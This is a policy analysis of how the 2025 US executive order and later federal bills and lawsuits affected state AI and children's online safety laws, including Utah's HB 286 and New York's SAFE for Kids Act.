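At the signing, Sacks said of state laws, "We're not going to push back on all of them", and promised to protect children's safety (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). His earlier post, which the Center for American Progress reprints, was narrower. He wrote that preemption would not apply to "generally applicable" state laws, such as those requiring platforms to protect children from predators and sexually explicit material. A state law written specifically for AI companions might not be exempt. The White House's later proposal for Congress, quoted in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, used the same "generally applicable" qualifier.

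Some law firms were more reassuring than the order's text justified. ZwillGen wrote that child safety protections were "explicitly carved out from federal preemption efforts". Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* presented section 8(b) as confirming Sacks's promise. Both statements are accurate only for the proposed legislation. *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House's summary of the order, does not mention the exemption, although it cites the Take It Down Act as proof of Trump's commitment to children.

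Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford made the best case for optimism, despite disliking the order and agreeing that the exemption formally covers only the recommendations. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, predicted that officials would apply the exemption to the rest of the order anyway. Dozens of states have banned AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Those laws mostly punish the people who make or share it rather than the companies that build the models, so they barely conflict with a policy of limiting burdens on the industry. Suing states over them would, in Pfefferkorn's view, be politically disastrous, and the government would not have enough staff to challenge every state AI law.

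Pfefferkorn expected that officials would also leave alone laws on children's use of chatbots. Her example was a state ban on chatbots telling minors how to make a noose. Such a ban would technically make a model withhold truthful information, but she doubted the administration would challenge it.

Her argument is very convincing for abuse images but less so for chatbots and social media feeds, because rules on chatbots and feeds do burden large AI companies. Her first reason therefore does not apply to them, and the prediction depends on politics and limited staff, both of which can change. Sacks has since left his post, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. States also could not enforce his promise in court, because this order, like most executive orders, creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

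### New York's law on addictive feeds

New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 is a good test because it is the kind of law Fairplay had in mind when it mentioned addictive algorithms. The New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions* defines a feed as addictive if a platform selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The Senate's *Section 1501 Prohibition of addictive feeds* prohibits a platform from providing such a feed unless it has used reasonable methods to determine that the user is not a minor, or a parent has consented. A 15-year-old in Buffalo could still search for videos, exchange messages and see posts from accounts she follows, but without a parent's consent, the app could not choose videos for her based on what she watched last week.

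The moratorium of June 2025 would probably have covered this law, because software that recommends videos fits the moratorium's broad definition of an automated decision system. New York could have claimed the exemption for child online safety. It could also have pointed out that the law's definition never mentions AI, and would apply equally if employees picked each teenager's videos by hand. But no large platform works that way, so nearly all of the law's burden falls on automated systems, as with the ELVIS Act, and a company could have argued strongly that this burden was disproportionate. The moratorium would have bound New York only if the state accepted the federal money attached to it, though Cantwell feared that the Commerce Department could leave states no choice.

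The executive order does not define "State AI law," so New York's act may not count as one. If it does, the Commerce Department does not have to list it, because the sequence in which an app shows videos is neither true nor false, and the act mainly requires age checks and parental consent, not public reports. The secretary could still decide that the act is onerous.

The task force could sue whether or not the law was on the list, but two of its suggested arguments would be weak. The act does not apply when the user is physically outside New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1507*, which makes it harder to accuse the state of regulating the rest of the country. The same section rules out liability that would be inconsistent with the 1998 federal children's privacy law, which makes it harder to argue that the act conflicts with that law.

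A free speech argument would be more promising. The technology trade group NetChoice has called similar laws "categorically unconstitutional" in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*. The Justice Department could adopt that view and could then also deny that the law was "otherwise lawful", a condition of the exemption in section 8.

The funding conditions could put pressure on New York even if no court ruled against its law. If the Commerce Department listed the act, the state would lose its remaining non-deployment funds. Another agency could ask New York to stop enforcing the act in return for a grant. Mock noted that state legislators have to pass a budget during their session, so they would need to replace any lost federal money.

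The order's instructions to the FCC and FTC concern disclosure and truthful outputs, so they have little to do with the act. New York would have protection only in the recommendations to Congress, and only if officials accepted the act as a lawful child safety measure.

New York went ahead with its SAFE for Kids Act. Its attorney general released the final rules on July 28, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 25, 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026).

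## Whether child safety laws were spared in 2026, and Golin's response to new federal bills

In December 2025, Fairplay doubted that the order's exemption for child safety laws would work in practice. Two months later, the White House opposed a Utah bill that was partly meant to protect children from chatbots.

### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored the bill, HB 286. In the floor debate, he said a teenager named Adam had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026).

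The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have applied mainly to companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. The bill would have required these companies to publish and follow two safety plans. The first was a child protection plan for any chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. It had to explain how the company assessed and reduced the risk that the chatbot would behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury, self-harm or severe emotional distress. The second plan covered catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

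The bill required both plans to cover the use of outside evaluators, and it required companies to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Utah could have fined companies up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Roughly half of the bill concerned children, and it also protected employees who reported dangers.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated February 12, calls the bill "unfixable" and says the White House is "categorically opposed" to it. The only reason given is that the bill goes against the administration's AI agenda. Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reports that the memo went to the state senate's Republican majority leader. White House officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any changes that would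 satisfy them.

A House committee backed HB 286 unanimously, but the House majority leader set it aside on the floor, and it never got a final vote. The House filed it with the session's failed bills on March 6, according to BillTrack50. The memo is probably why the bill failed, since House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about a state writing rules that touch on national security.

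MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill* that the administration had targeted a child safety bill despite promising to leave such laws alone. Schultz's explanation fits the half of the bill about catastrophes, but not the half about children. If national security was the problem, the White House could have asked Fiefia to cut the catastrophe provisions and keep the child safety ones, but it ruled that out by calling the bill unfixable.

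The best evidence that child safety laws were spared is Fiefia's second bill, HB 438, which covered companion chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. It would have required these chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, and banned them from producing content for minors that promotes suicide or sexual behavior. Cabrera (2026) reports in *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* that HB 438 kept advancing after the memo, and there is no sign that the White House opposed it. The bill failed in the Senate by three votes. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said the White House wanted states "to do everything [they] can to protect kids", according to PBS Utah's *What's Next for Bills That Didn't Pass the Legislature*.

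The White House seems to have objected to Utah regulating the largest AI developers, rather than to Utah protecting children. Lobbying against a bill is also not preemption, and the order's exemption did not forbid it. But Utah lost a child protection measure because of federal pressure, which is close to what Fairplay had feared.

### Federal action against state laws

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force in a Justice Department memo dated January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*. On April 24 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI law, the only state law Trump had named in the order. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, but exempted some discrimination meant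 to advance diversity. The department's argument did not concern children. Its announcement did not mention the task force, but Jenner & Block wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the order might well have prompted the move.

The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline for listing onerous state laws and still had not published a list when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case. It is unclear whether the department has published one since. Without a list, no state could lose broadband money for having a listed law.

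The FTC was also late, voting 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the proposal treats a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced the law by then, as Sequeira points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

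In August the Justice Department came closer to attacking a child safety law. It filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI nudification technology, which turns ordinary photos into fake nudes, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The ban protects adults as well as children, so the case only partly tests the exemption. But Fairplay and its allies had cited fake pornographic images of girls among the harms in their letter on the defense bill. Pfefferkorn had predicted that officials would leave laws against AI-made child abuse images alone, partly because those laws mostly punish users. Minnesota's ban targets the tool, so it burdens the companies that offer it.

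No federal lawsuit against a state law written mainly to protect children has come to light. States have also kept passing AI laws. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found in June that legislators had given up some of their broadest proposals but were writing narrower ones, including some on how chatbots interact with children. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) describes interest from both parties in regulating AI at the state level, which CCIA, a technology industry group, has no reason to welcome.

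States are also enforcing their older laws. On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for marketing ChatGPT as safe, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. They sued under general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which the White House says it wants to spare.

On enforcement, Pfefferkorn's forecast has been more accurate than Fairplay's. The main exception is the Utah memo. It suggests that counting lawsuits misses part of the order's effect, because a bill that fails under pressure never becomes a law anyone can sue over.

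### The March recommendations to Congress

The exemption in section 8(b) formally covered only the White House's recommendations for a federal law, so they are its most direct test. The White House published them on March 20 as the *National Policy Framework* (2026).

Officials asked Congress to give parents tools to manage their children's privacy, screen time and accounts. AI services that minors are likely to use would need features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. They would also need age checks, though a parent's statement of the child's age could be enough. Existing limits on collecting children's data would apply to AI training and targeted advertising. If Congress passed these measures, children would gain some protection even in states that have passed none of their own. But officials also warned against "open-ended liability", which is hard to reconcile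 with the duty of care that Fairplay wants.

They asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under their proposal, states could not regulate AI development or punish a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. If a student used an app to make a fake nude of a classmate, the state could punish the student, but perhaps not the company that developed the AI model.

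Under the March wording, states would keep their "generally applicable" laws protecting children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material, even where AI made the images. This is narrower than the exemption in the order, in which Trump told officials not to propose preempting lawful "State AI laws" on child safety. HB 438 would have been such a law, but it was written for one kind of AI product and so was not generally applicable. Its survival under the March wording would depend on whether it imposed an undue burden.

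This is the strongest evidence for Fairplay's prediction, since the exemption shrank in the one place where it was supposed to apply. It is not conclusive, because hourly reminders are a light burden and Congress might well spare laws like HB 438 when it writes the actual text. But a state that wanted stricter rules for chatbots could no longer point to a clear promise that those rules would be exempt.

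### Golin on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

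Golin responded the same day in Fairplay's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Falls Short* (2026). He said the draft did nothing about harms that AI chatbots and platforms had already caused children: suicide, sexual exploitation, and the mental health effects of compulsive use and unhealthy attachment. He also objected that it would encourage schools to use AI before anyone had proved it "safe or effective". That objection would apply even if the draft left state law alone. His condition was that the bill "cannot restrict states' ability to keep our children safe from AI's rapidly evolving harms".

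The case for the draft is that it answered Hinkle's main complaint about the 2025 moratorium, that Congress offered no safeguards of its own. Obernolte and Trahan proposed federal duties and a ban on state laws about developing AI, but not about using it, that would last three years instead of ten. The White House had made a reasonable argument in March for treating development as a federal matter, because a company trains a model once and then offers it in every state. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, though industry, labor and civil society groups all opposed it.

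Golin would presumably reply that the federal duties addressed the wrong risks for his purposes. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to kill himself is a tragedy, but AI bills generally don't count it as a catastrophe. Utah's bill, for example, set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people, so Fiefia needed a separate plan for children.

His concern about state powers is harder to assess. A law like HB 438 would probably have survived because it regulates a finished product, but a law requiring developers to train their models not to discuss suicide methods with minors might have been blocked. HB 286 falls between these. Fiefia insisted that it did not touch development, but it would have required companies to publish summaries of their child safety assessments before releasing a new model in a chatbot. Golin was therefore right to say only that the draft "risks limiting"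 what states could do. His condition goes further. Taken literally, it would rule out even a narrow and temporary ban on state laws if the ban covered any child protection law.

### The offer to trade preemption for KOSA

Later that month, the White House began openly negotiating the trade that advocates had suspected in December 2025. It offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for preempting state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported on June 10 in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The package would include KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses.

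Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, negotiated on the Senate side. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, her office ruled out a "blanket preemption" that would override every state law on AI or children's safety. The White House met with several conservative groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and reportedly with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, but would not say which bills it supported.

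This was a better offer than the one advocates had feared in December, because Blackburn wanted KOSA to include a duty of care, which the House version lacked. But states could still have lost laws on chatbots, which KOSA mostly does not cover. Golin did not mention the offer in his statements of June 4 and August 5. The condition he set on June 4 would rule it out unless it left states free to protect children from AI.

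Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, saw no reason to connect the two subjects. "Certainly we don't need to tie it to bad AI policy," she said, according to Axios.

### The KIDS Act and the argument over its floor

On June 29 the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The package contains new versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0, which Brett Guthrie, the committee chairman, negotiated with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. It would ban targeted advertising to all minors and give them default protections against features that encourage compulsive use, location sharing and contact from unknown adults, but it still has no duty of care.

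The biggest change from the December bills was in how they treated state law. In Fairplay's *KIDS Act Statement* (2026), members of ParentsSOS welcomed "a federal floor that protects states' ability to pass stronger laws". Fairplay wrote that both parties and both chambers now agreed that online safety legislation "should not preempt state law in any way". After the vote, Fairplay (2026) called the bill a valuable but insufficient step.

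Senator Cantwell said the wording would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who sponsors KOSA with Blackburn, said preemption "should not be a part of it, period". A week earlier he had called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Pallone replied that the House had written the language specifically to let states pass and enforce stronger laws, including those with a duty of care.

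Both sides could be right, because a federal law can let states pass stronger statutes and still make it harder for families to sue under general rules on negligence or defective products, which come largely from judges. Pallone's support carries some weight because he warned in December that the earlier bills could stop bereaved parents from suing. But he was describing what the House intended, and companies would ask courts to follow the bill's text.

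Fairplay was right about the principle but claimed too much by saying "in any way." Cantwell and Blumenthal wanted states to keep more power, so their objections support the idea that the Senate agreed with Fairplay's goal. The two senators disputed whether the House had achieved it.

Golin repeated the point on August 5, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA. The vote was unanimous, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026). Golin acknowledged "important differences" between the two versions but said leaders in Congress agreed "that states should be able to continue to pass and enforce their own laws." His statement is more careful than Fairplay's wording in June because it describes what leaders want rather than what the bills do. It also concerns only children's online safety. Golin thanked Senator Ted Cruz, who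 had led the campaign for the AI moratorium a year earlier, for making KOSA a priority.

The Fairplay release also has Golin's most specific comments on AI. He welcomed two chatbot bills that the committee approved the same day, the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act. He said they would set strong defaults for a chatbot's long-term memory, ban advertising to minors through chatbots, ban training AI on minors' data, and prohibit features that cause compulsive use. He still wanted Congress to add basic requirements for safe design, which would address his June complaint about suicide and exploitation more directly.

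### Where the bills stand after the November elections

The House and Senate had not agreed on a version of KOSA by October 9, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) described hopes for a compromise after the midterms. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted the compromise to include a minimum age for social media. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again.

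The Democrats' House win in November has already affected the AI bill. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill spares protections for minors, generally applicable laws and rules for businesses that use AI. If Utah tried again with HB 286, the plan for catastrophes would probably be preempted, but the plan for children might survive.

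On November 19, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. That is close to the condition Golin set in June. Golin does not appear to have commented on Trahan's proposal, and his latest known statement on any of these bills is from August 5.
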